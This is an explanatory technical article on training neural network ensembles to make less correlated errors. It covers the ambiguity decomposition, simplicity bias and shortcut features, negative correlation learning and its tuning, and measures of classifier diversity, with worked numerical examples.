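# Training ensembles to disagree: methods for making models' errors less correlated

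## Why members of an ensemble should make different errors

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that attempt the same task and whose outputs are combined into one prediction, usually by averaging or majority vote. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that an ensemble of similar networks can reduce the error that remains after a single network has been carefully tuned. The gain depends on members making mistakes on different inputs, because a member that repeats another's mistake cannot correct it. Neural networks trained with the same method on the same data often make the same mistakes, so since the 1990s researchers have worked on training methods that make members' errors less alike.

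Most of this work starts from supervised training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The engineer collects inputs with known answers (the labels) and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the labels. An algorithm, typically some form of stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The weights start at random values and the algorithm processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks.

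A deep ensemble gets all its variety from each network's random initialization and the random order of its training examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the recipe that later work uses as a baseline. It trains several networks (five by default) on the whole training set and averages their predicted probabilities. The networks are trained independently, so no member's training depends on what the others have learned. The paper also reports that bagging, an older technique that trains each member on a resample of the data drawn with replacement, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

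### What an average gains from disagreement

For predictions that are numbers, and for squared error, there is an exact answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it in a few lines. Take one input with true value y, let the members predict f₁, …, f_M, and write f̄ for their mean, which is the ensemble's prediction. Each member's error splits into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

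fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and what remains rearranges to

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus the members' spread around their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby named the spread the ambiguity, and the equation is now called the ambiguity decomposition. It also holds for weighted averages if the weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

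Suppose the true value is 1 and three members predict 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.08. The mean of the predictions is exactly 1, so their spread around it is also 0.08. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.08 − 0.08 = 0, even though every member was wrong.

More spread does not always make an ensemble more accurate. Three members that all predict 1.0 also give an ensemble error of zero, with no spread. The equation guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but extra spread helps only if it raises the average member's error by less than the increase in spread. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples and withheld a different part of the data from each, which increases the spread but also makes every member a little worse. With 40 examples withheld per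 network, the ensemble did only as well as with none withheld. They reported that in other set-ups, the curve of ensemble error against the number of examples withheld could take almost any form.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For this loss, the counterpart of the ambiguity is the Jensen gap, which is the average of the members' losses minus the loss of their averaged prediction. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to measure predictive diversity, meaning how much the members' outputs differ. For any convex loss, the gap is never negative, and it is zero when the members are identical. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are about 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged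 probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so the gap is about 0.14.

Methods that work on unlabelled data can estimate the ambiguity, because it does not contain y. Computing the Jensen gap for cross-entropy requires labels, since the gap depends on the probability of the correct class.

With both losses, whether more diversity helps the ensemble depends on how much it lowers the quality of the individual members. For decision trees, the added diversity outweighs the drop in quality. As Abe and colleagues recount, bagging trains each tree on a resample of the data, random forests also restrict the features each tree may use, and both methods produce worse individual trees but a better ensemble. It is much less clear whether large neural networks can benefit in the same way.

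### Adding members does not remove shared errors

A different calculation shows why a larger ensemble is no substitute for a more varied one. Treat each member's error, its prediction minus the true value, as a quantity that varies from input to input around zero, with variance σ². Let any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of M such errors adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances and divides by M²:

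[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

The second term shrinks as members join. The first does not contain M at all. Setting σ² to 1 gives these values for the ensemble's mean squared error:

| Members | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| no limit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Five members with correlation 0.8 remove only 16% of the error, and adding more members cannot bring it below 80% of a single member's error. Two members with correlation 0.2 get below that limit. If the pairs differ, the same formula holds with the average variance and average covariance in place of σ² and ρσ². The formula also agrees with the ambiguity decomposition, since the average member's error here is σ² and the expected spread is (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)σ², or 0.16σ² for the five highly correlated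 members.

Majority voting also works better when members make different errors. If three classifiers each fail on 20% of inputs, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 20%, so the second and third classifiers add no accuracy. For classifiers, error correlation therefore means how much more often two members are wrong on the same inputs than they would be if their errors were independent.

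The formula treats ρ as given, so it doesn't explain why ρ would be high among neural networks that start from unrelated random weights.

### Data that fit more than one hypothesis

One reason is that a training set can be underspecified, meaning that several hypotheses fit it equally well but differ on new inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, citing *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for the idea. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the ground both score perfectly on these photographs. They would disagree about a cow in the desert, but the training set contains no such photograph.

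Source data are the labelled examples a model is trained on. Target data come from the distribution where people will use the model, and are usually unlabelled. Lee and colleagues define a near-optimal set as all the functions in a model class whose expected loss on the source distribution is at most some small ε. Any two functions in the set give nearly identical predictions on source data, including held-out source data, so researchers cannot use an ordinary validation score to choose between them. The functions can still disagree widely on the target data.

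A model can do poorly on the target data when it learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the source data. Lee and colleagues give an example from earlier work on chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does well on patients already being treated but worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be more useful.

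When several hypotheses fit the training data, ensemble members tend to fail together because separate training runs tend to learn the same one. If each run learned one of them at random, a deep ensemble would contain a mixture of cow detectors and grass detectors, and its error correlation might be quite low even though the task is underspecified.

### Simplicity bias and the MNIST-CIFAR dataset

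Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it on data where they controlled which features were available. For their synthetic data, they defined a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using it. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate across five bands, which they call a 5-slab.

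Their picture dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, follows the same plan. Shah and colleagues made each image by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph of an object from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class combines a zero and a car, and every image in the second combines a one and a truck. The dataset has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The digit predicts the label perfectly, and the object predicts it almost perfectly. A standard network that they trained on the car and truck pictures alone reached 95.4% accuracy. If the label is meant to stand for the object, the digit is a shortcut that predicts every source label. This is a case of complete spurious correlation, in which no labelled example distinguishes the shortcut from the intended feature.

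Shah and colleagues trained four image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on the stacked images, and all four classified them perfectly. To find out which half the networks depended on, they shuffled one half among the test images, so that it no longer carried any information about the label, and left the other half unchanged. They then measured AUC, which is how well a model ranks one class above the other, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the objects left the AUC at 1.00 for every network, while shuffling the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.52. The networks had learned almost nothing usable from the object half, and other choices of digits and objects gave the same result.

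Later work supports this finding. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a ResNet-18 was trained on similar stacked images labeled by object, but its test answers matched the digit's label about 99% of the time. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used standard training on a small fully connected network with MNIST-CIFAR. Replacing the digits with those of the other class made nearly all the network's answers wrong, while swapping the objects had no effect. Yunis adds that, as far as he knows, there is no generic solution to simplicity bias.

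He also gives an intuition for the mechanism. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, becomes very small on examples that the network already classifies well. Once the network has used the digit to bring the loss close to zero, further training does little to teach it the difference between a car and a truck. For a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset with one linear feature and one 3-slab feature, Shah and colleagues proved that training leaves the slab weights close to their random starting values, and that the weights on the linear feature exceed them by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input dimensions.

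The bias can reduce accuracy even on data like the training data. In one synthetic test, Shah and colleagues gave networks an easy feature that could predict at most 95% of labels, alongside harder 7-slab features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the easy feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, although the same architectures reached 100% without the easy feature. Trying 180 combinations of training settings for each architecture did not change this.

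### When random starts are enough

Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, using synthetic data rather than MNIST-CIFAR, and the results depended on the dataset. In the first dataset, every feature was a 5-slab, so all were equally simple. Networks with different random starts relied on different features. Each network classified about 75% of test inputs correctly, because the training set was deliberately small and the networks overfitted. Combining five networks raised accuracy by roughly 15%, and combining ten raised it by roughly 20%.

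The second dataset had one easy but very noisy feature, which allowed at most 75% accuracy, and many harder features without noise. Every network used the noisy feature. The members misclassified the same inputs, so ρ in the variance formula was close to 1, and ensembles of three, five and ten all remained at 75%.

Waterbirds is a benchmark of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, usually matches the kind of bird. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched picture from the source data, so that the background predicted the label completely. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, normally birds on the wrong background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Lee and colleagues also describe a less extreme failure on a toy problem with three input features. Independently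 trained models all used roughly the same mixture of the three features rather than all relying on one, so the ensemble still missed most of the hypotheses that fitted the data.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias rely on semi-synthetic data such as MNIST-CIFAR because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. These datasets are built so that one feature is far easier to learn than the rest. Natural photographs probably offer several cues of comparable difficulty, which would make them more like the dataset where random starts worked. Deep ensembles do improve on single networks on many standard benchmarks. Shah and colleagues suggest that these improvements may come from combining several simple,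 noisy cues such as colour and texture, while harder ones such as shape go unlearned. This seems reasonable, though their experiments on synthetic data cannot establish it for photographs. If they are right, deep ensembles work well against noise but do little about a shortcut that every member learns first.

### Three different aims

People who want more varied members want them for different reasons, and the literature does not always keep the reasons apart.

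The oldest reason for wanting members to make different errors is to lower the ensemble's average error. The ensemble's output is the mean of all its members' predictions, and the ambiguity decomposition describes the gain from their disagreement. Negative correlation learning pursues this gain by adding a term to the training loss that rewards members for deviating from the mean. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that this method exploits the decomposition directly.

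A second aim is to cover rival hypotheses. When the data are underspecified, at least one member should learn the intended feature. The others can be useless on the target data, provided someone can later identify the member that learned it. Disagreement losses, which push members towards different or statistically independent predictions on unlabelled inputs, mostly serve this purpose.

Another reason to want different errors is to get reliable uncertainty estimates. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy, so a network can be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse. They also want the reported uncertainty to rise on inputs unlike the training data. Repulsion methods, which add an update term that pushes similar members apart, aim for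 reliable uncertainty estimates and come mainly from Bayesian statistics.

When members of an ensemble disagree strongly on an input, some of them must be badly wrong there. This follows from the decomposition, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. From 800 random candidates they picked the one with the largest spread, and their networks learned the square wave better than networks that received random examples. Agreement, however, does not show that the members are right. Five networks that all rely on the digit agree on every MNIST-CIFAR image, including those where the digit is misleading.

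Disagreement between members can help an ensemble express uncertainty or offer alternative hypotheses without lowering its error, as a hypothetical pair shows. Suppose every source image shows either a zero above a car or a one above a truck, and the label is meant to follow the object. One member reads only the digit, and the other reads only the object, with about 95% accuracy. On test images that combine digits and objects at random, the digit reader is right half the time. If both members are equally confident, their average is right on nearly all the images where digit and object point to the same class and on about half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 75%. The average expresses uncertainty quite well, since it is undecided on just those images that the source data left open. The pair is even better as a set of hypotheses, because anyone who learns that the object matters can discard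 the digit reader and get 95% accuracy. But the average is 20 points less accurate than the object reader alone. If the target data turn out to resemble the source data after all, the digit reader alone is already perfect and the second member adds nothing.

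## Negative correlation learning on labelled data

Negative correlation learning is one of the earliest methods for deliberately making ensemble members differ, and it needs only the labelled training set. Liu and Yao introduced it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). They trained small networks at the same time, so each update could take account of the other networks' current predictions. A companion paper, *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks* (1999), describes tests on the Mackey-Glass time series and Australian credit-card assessments.

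### The penalty and its gradient

For each labelled example, every member makes a prediction fᵢ, and the algorithm computes their mean f̄. It then gives each member a loss with two parts, the member's own squared error and λ times a penalty pᵢ:

Lᵢ = ½(fᵢ − y)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ(fⱼ − f̄)

The penalty multiplies the member's deviation from the mean by the summed deviations of all the others. It would be positive if the member and the rest deviated in the same direction. But deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the others' deviations always add up to −(fᵢ − f̄), and therefore

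pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)²

The penalty is never positive. It lowers a member's loss when the member's prediction is far from the ensemble mean in either direction. Averaged over the members, the penalty equals the negative of the ambiguity.

To get the gradient, hold f̄ and the other members' predictions fixed. The squared error contributes fᵢ − y. Only the first factor of the product changes with fᵢ, so the penalty contributes λ times the others' summed deviations, which is −λ(fᵢ − f̄). Together they give

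(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄) = (1 − λ)(fᵢ − y) + λ(f̄ − y)

At λ = 0, each member is trained only on its own error, as in a deep ensemble. At λ = 1, each member is trained only on the ensemble's error, as if the members were parts of one large network whose output is f̄. Values in between mix the two errors.

Holding f̄ fixed looks like an approximation, since f̄ moves whenever fᵢ does. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, note that the update is nevertheless equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on one loss for the whole ensemble, the members' average squared error minus λ times the ambiguity. The terms that come from the movement of f̄ cancel, again because deviations sum to zero. Substituting the ambiguity decomposition turns this loss into

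(1 − λ) × average member error + λ × ensemble error

Take the earlier example of a target of 1 and predictions of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean is exactly 1, so f̄ − y is zero and the gradients are:

| Prediction | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Training moves each prediction against its gradient. With λ = 0, all three predictions move towards 1. With λ = 0.5, they move half as fast, and with λ = 1 they stay where they are because their mean is already 1. If the third member predicts 1.1 instead of 0.8, the mean becomes 1.1, and at λ = 1 every member has a gradient of 0.1. All three predictions then move down, including the remaining 0.8, which was already too low.

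If training could move each prediction freely, negative correlation learning with λ below 1 would only slow the members' convergence on one another, not drive them apart as its name suggests. The gradients of two members differ by (1 − λ)(fᵢ − fⱼ), but the average gradient is f̄ − y whatever the value of λ, so λ would have no effect on how fast the mean approaches the target. At λ = 1 nothing reduces the members' differences, including offsets that cancel in the average and carry no information, a problem known as learner collusion. Above 1 the differences grow. Reeve and Brown recount that earlier work put the upper limit for λ at M/(M − 1), and that a later proof showed the weights diverge for any λ above 1.

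Papers scale λ differently, so the same value may represent different penalty strengths. The derivation above differentiates the product form of the penalty. Differentiating −(fᵢ − f̄)² with f̄ fixed gives a term twice as large, unless the loss includes another factor of ½. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared form without that factor, so in its notation the ensemble trains as one model at λ = 0.5. Before copying a value from a paper, it helps to work out which λ corresponds to joint training there.

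### Diversity as inverse regularisation

When Reeve and Brown trained ensembles of 100 small members on six regression datasets, test error on five of them rose sharply as λ approached 1, although training error kept falling. The rise seems odd because at λ = 1 the training loss is exactly the ensemble's squared error, which the user wants to be small.

They explain this with effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly a model's fitted values respond to changes in the training labels:

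df = Σₙ ∂f̄(xₙ)/∂yₙ

A model that ignores the labels has zero degrees of freedom, and one that reproduces all N labels exactly has N. In ordinary least squares, df is the number of parameters. A result by the statistician Charles Stein connects df to overfitting. If the labels contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², then on average

true error = training error + σ²(2df/N − 1)

Here the true error is the squared distance from the underlying noise-free function. The gap between training error and true error therefore grows with the degrees of freedom and with the noise in the labels.

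Reeve and Brown derived an exact formula for df when each member puts trainable weights on its own fixed set of H features. It shows that df rises with λ, at an increasing rate, while training error falls. The formula becomes very simple if the features of different members are uncorrelated:

df = HM / [M(1 − λ) + λ]

With 100 members, ten features each and at least 1,000 training examples, this gives:

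| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 10 | 20 | 92 | 503 | 1,000 |

The ensemble has 1,000 weights in every column. At λ = 0, each member fits the target using only its own ten features, and averaging divides each member's contribution by 100, so the ensemble underfits. At λ = 1, training fits all 1,000 weights jointly to the labels, so the ensemble can also fit label noise.

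Regularisation makes a model less sensitive to its training data. Raising λ has the opposite effect, so Reeve and Brown describe diversity as *inverse* regularisation. They make the link exact for weight decay, a common technique that adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. After each member's features are rescaled, λ times the ensemble's output equals the output of a jointly trained model with weight decay of strength (1 − λ)/(M²λ), which falls to zero at λ = 1. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* also attributes the method's tendency to overfit noise to the lack of regularisation at λ = 1, where the ensemble trains as a single model.

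In the fixed-feature setting, Reeve and Brown also proved that if the labels contain any noise, some λ below 1 has a lower expected error than λ = 1. The best value can still be extremely close to 1. On the Kinematics dataset, a grid search with steps of 0.05 gave 1.00, which seemed to contradict the theorem, but a finer search found the optimum at about 1 − 10⁻¹².

These proofs do not cover networks that learn their own features. Reeve and Brown estimated df for such networks by training an ensemble, adding a very small random change to the labels, training again, and measuring how much the predictions changed in response. They used 30 networks with three to five layers of five units each. Estimated df again rose with λ, and training error fell. This supports the general pattern, but the networks were tiny by present standards, so the results give little indication of where the best λ lies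 for a large model.

### Choosing λ

When the features are fixed, Stein's result can be used to choose λ without repeated cross-validation. Reeve and Brown first estimate the noise variance from the errors of the λ = 0 ensemble. For any candidate λ, they can then compute the trained ensemble directly, along with its training error and df, and combine these two quantities with the noise variance to estimate the true error. A standard one-dimensional search finds the λ with the lowest estimate.

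They compared this procedure with five-fold cross-validation on 20 datasets. Test errors were about the same, but the new procedure took much less time. For example, it took 4 seconds instead of 30 on Kinematics, and 124 instead of 830 on the largest dataset. The two methods sometimes chose very different values of λ with little effect on test error. On the Machine dataset, cross-validation chose an average λ of 0.40 and the Stein estimate chose 0.91, but both had a test error of 0.76.

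On seven of the 20 datasets, both methods chose 0.99, probably because nearly all the change in degrees of freedom takes place between 0.9 and 1, as the table shows. An evenly spaced grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 would skip that range. For an ensemble of many small members, it makes more sense to space the candidates by their distance from 1, as in 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, criticises negative correlation learning for this narrow useful range and proposes a different loss, whose gradient is proportional to

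(fᵢ − y) + k × Σⱼ≠ᵢ(fⱼ − y)

Members train independently at k = 0 and as one model at k = 1. Zou reports better results than the baselines on several public regression and classification datasets, and more even changes in diversity as k varies. For squared error, though, a little algebra shows that this gradient points in the same direction as that of negative correlation learning with

k = λ / [M(1 − λ) + λ]

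For 100 members, λ = 0.99 corresponds to k ≈ 0.5, so varying k between 0 and 1 mostly stretches out the part of the λ scale where the ensemble changes fastest. This makes tuning easier, but it should not produce ensembles that a careful search over λ could not find.

Deep networks have no closed-form solution, and the perturbation estimate requires a second training run for every candidate λ. The obvious alternative is to choose the λ that gives the ensemble the lowest loss on held-out labelled data. The average member's loss would be misleading, because raising λ usually makes individual members worse even when the ensemble improves.

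### What changes for classification

With cross-entropy, the size of the diversity term depends on whether the ensemble averages its members' logits or their probabilities. Logits are the raw scores a classifier computes for each class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

The earlier pair of members gave the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and averaging those probabilities left a gap of 0.14. If there are only two classes, averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.66, with a loss of 0.41 and a gap of 0.24. The same two members appear 70% more diverse when their logits are averaged.

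Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, derived a decomposition for any loss that is twice differentiable. They expand each member's loss around the mean output. The first-order terms cancel when averaged, which leaves

average member loss = ensemble loss + ½ × average of dᵢᵀDdᵢ + remainder

where dᵢ is the vector of member i's deviations from the mean and D is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the mean. For squared error the remainder is zero and the equation reduces to the ambiguity decomposition. For cross-entropy with averaged logits, the remainder is bounded, and D depends on the ensemble's own probabilities. With two classes and a probability q for one of them, the entries of D have size q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the ensemble is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The same disagreement in logits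 therefore counts for much less on inputs where the ensemble is confident. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the remainder can grow without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so the approximation is unreliable exactly where the ensemble is badly wrong.

Their training objective avoids computing D:

λ × ensemble loss + (1 − λ) × average member loss

This has the same form as the rewritten squared-error loss, but any other loss can replace squared error. It also covers several methods that other researchers had proposed separately.

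Buschjäger and colleagues tested the objective on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, with ensembles of 16 convolutional networks. Their baselines included bagging, gradient boosting and snapshot ensembles, which save one network at several points during its training. The best λ was between 0.9 and 1 for the weakest networks and between 0 and 0.7 for the largest, so the value of joint training depended on model size. Another baseline, stochastic multiple choice learning, updates only the member with the lowest loss on each example. With the weakest networks, its ensembles were about as diverse as those trained with λ = 0.8, but their accuracy was roughly 5%, below that of a single network.

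The method is likely to help less when members are powerful. Buschjäger and colleagues point out that if all members reach zero loss on the training data, their predictions can't differ there, so members can only disagree on those examples by fitting them less well. The problem is worse for shortcuts. A digit reader and an object reader agree on nearly every MNIST-CIFAR training image, so the loss is almost the same for that pair as for two digit readers. Whatever the value of λ, the loss therefore does little to push a member towards using the object.

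### Results with deep networks

The largest reported gains come from regression. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained many heads, which are ensemble members that share most of their network, and gave each a different subset of the shared image network's final features. For counting people in photographs of crowds, they used 64 heads. Compared with a conventional ensemble, this reduced the average miscount from 380.5 to 288.4 people per image on UCF_CC_50, which has only 50 photographs. The miscount fell by 20% and 12% on the two parts of the Shanghaitech dataset, and by 45% on WorldExpo'10. Accuracy in predicting personality ratings from video rose only from 0.917 to 0.918.

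Accuracy depended heavily on the number of heads. On the first part of Shanghaitech, the average miscount was 105.4 with one head, 73.5 with 64 and 179.4 with 128. The heads divide a fixed number of features among them, so when there are too many heads, each has too few features to count accurately.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement in crowd counting came from the penalty. Zhang, Shi and colleagues recommend λ between 0.001 and 0.01, on their scale where 0.5 is joint training. By the gradient formula, at least 98% of the weight then remains on each head's own error. An error reduction of 45% seems surprisingly large for such a small change, although the effect could add up over a long training run, and other differences between the training runs may have contributed. The team also left out a full comparison with separately trained networks because of the computation it would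 have required.

For classification, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, used eight heads on a shared network and averaged their probabilities. With this rule the diversity term is exactly the Jensen gap, which they call Bregman information. Each head's loss combines its own cross-entropy with λ times its share of this term. (The published formula adds the share, which would draw heads together. Rewarding diversity means subtracting it, and the paper reports that diversity went up, so this is probably a misprint.)

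The most informative comparison is with the same heads at λ = 0, because it separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of having several heads. The figures are test accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Dataset | Single network | Heads, λ = 0 | Heads with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 94.80 | 94.85 | 95.05 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 78.42 | 79.05 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 76.14 | 76.51 | 76.82 |
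| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 94.98 | 95.36 | 95.53 |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-100 | 77.78 | 78.48 | 78.82 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 77.37 | 78.12 | 78.45 |

The penalty adds between 0.17 and 0.63 points in each of the six rows. This consistency is some evidence that the gain is real, but the table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs, and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 is 20 test images. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, the best λ was 0.0001, so the heads trained almost independently there too.

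Sharing layers lowered accuracy by more than the penalty raised it. Eight ResNet50s with no shared layers reached 80.26% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.05% for the eight heads. This also casts doubt on one of the baselines, a deep ensemble trained with adversarial examples, which scored only 78.39% on the same dataset. The better argument for the heads is that they need much less computation than separate networks. On ImageNet they needed 4.5 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for a single ResNet50, while eight separate networks would need 32.8 billion.

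### Later variants

Many later methods still penalise similarity but no longer train all members at once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, train members one after another and add a loss term that moves each new member's probabilities away from those of the existing ensemble. They argue that the original penalty was unsuitable for classification, and that an earlier adaptation, AdaBoost.NC, lost information by recording only whether each member was right or wrong. Each new member also starts from the lower layers of the previous member, which saves training time.

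Sequential training is also common in work from 2026. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) applies the penalty to convolutional networks' features, so that each network learns different features from its predecessors. Yunis tried negative correlation learning on language models and trained the members in sequence because joint training can collapse to poor solutions.

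Other recent work uses only part of the method. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) leaves the forecasting models unchanged and sets each one's weight using its accuracy and its distance from the consensus. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) penalises correlation between the internal features of different heads. With two-layer heads, this raised a measure of their functional diversity from 0.015 to 0.52 and improved the detection of inputs just outside the training distribution, without reducing accuracy. A penalty that made the heads' weights orthogonal did not change their functional diversity.

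## Measuring diversity and detecting faked disagreement

Members with different weights can still give the same answers, so a test of diversity has to compare their outputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes this risk for heads that share a frozen network, since they all receive the same features, labels and loss. But comparing outputs can also mislead, because members can disagree more without complementing one another any better.

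### Four measures

The usual measures start from a count on held-out labelled data. For two members, let a be the share of inputs that both get right, b the share that only the first gets right, c the share that only the second gets right, and d the share that both get wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures built from such counts. Three of them, together with the Jensen gap, cover most practical needs:

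- The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the members choose different classes. With two classes it equals b + c. With more classes it also includes inputs on which both are wrong in different ways, which Kuncheva and Whitaker leave out. Counting different answers requires no labels.
- The both-wrong share is d, which the literature calls the double fault.
- The error correlation is ρ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]. It is zero when the errors are independent and 1 when they coincide.
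- The Jensen gap is the average member loss minus the ensemble loss.

For larger ensembles, the first three are averages over all pairs, while the Jensen gap takes in every member at once.

Disagreement is hard to interpret without the members' accuracies. Two binary classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, and only if their errors never overlap. A weaker member can easily exceed that limit:

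| Accuracies | Overlap of errors | Disagreement | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95% | complete | 0% | 5% | 1 |
| 95%, 95% | half | 5% | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 95%, 95% | independent | 9.5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| 95%, 95% | none | 10% | 0% | −0.05 |
| 95%, 80% | second repeats all of the first's errors | 15% | 5% | 0.46 |
| 95%, 80% | independent | 23% | 1% | 0 |

In the fifth row, the second member cannot correct any of the first's mistakes, yet the two disagree more than any pair of 95% classifiers could. The error correlation is also misleading here. It is 0.46, the highest possible for these two accuracies, but close to the 0.47 in the second row, where the members share only half their errors. A more direct check is to divide the share of cases both members get wrong by the better member's error rate. This gives 100% in the fifth row and 50% in the second.

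A weakness of the both-wrong share is that it falls as members become more accurate. Two identical classifiers with 97% accuracy are both wrong on 3% of inputs, while two independent ones with 80% accuracy are both wrong on 4%. The Jensen gap can also rise when a member gets worse. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gap is zero. If one of them drops to 0.1, the gap rises to 0.51, but the ensemble's loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69.

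### How well diversity predicts accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example with three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, but the average disagreement between pairs stays at two thirds.

In their experiments, the link between diversity and accuracy depended on what they held constant. They first simulated ensembles whose members were about equally accurate and whose pairs were all about equally dependent. Every diversity measure was then a good predictor of the gain from voting, with rank correlations above 0.93. Next they listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each get 18 of 30 inputs right, without restricting how dependent the pairs were, and most of the correlations fell to about 0.52. In one of these ensembles the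 errors were slightly negatively correlated on average, yet the majority vote got only 17 inputs right, one fewer than each member.

The link was even weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers for a breast cancer dataset, giving each classifier different input features. The correlations between the measures and the vote's improvement over the best member were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. Ensembles with a higher both-wrong share gained slightly more from voting, the opposite of what one would hope. This is probably because weak members leave more room for improvement. In a related study, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the both-wrong share and a measure of how unevenly errors fall across inputs correlated reasonably with voting accuracy. They had expected this because both measures are indirectly related to accuracy.

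Diversity scores are most useful for comparing ensembles whose members are about equally accurate. Measuring them reliably also takes a large held-out set. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy and independent errors will both fail on only two or three of 1,000 inputs on average, so an estimate of their error correlation from 1,000 inputs is very noisy.

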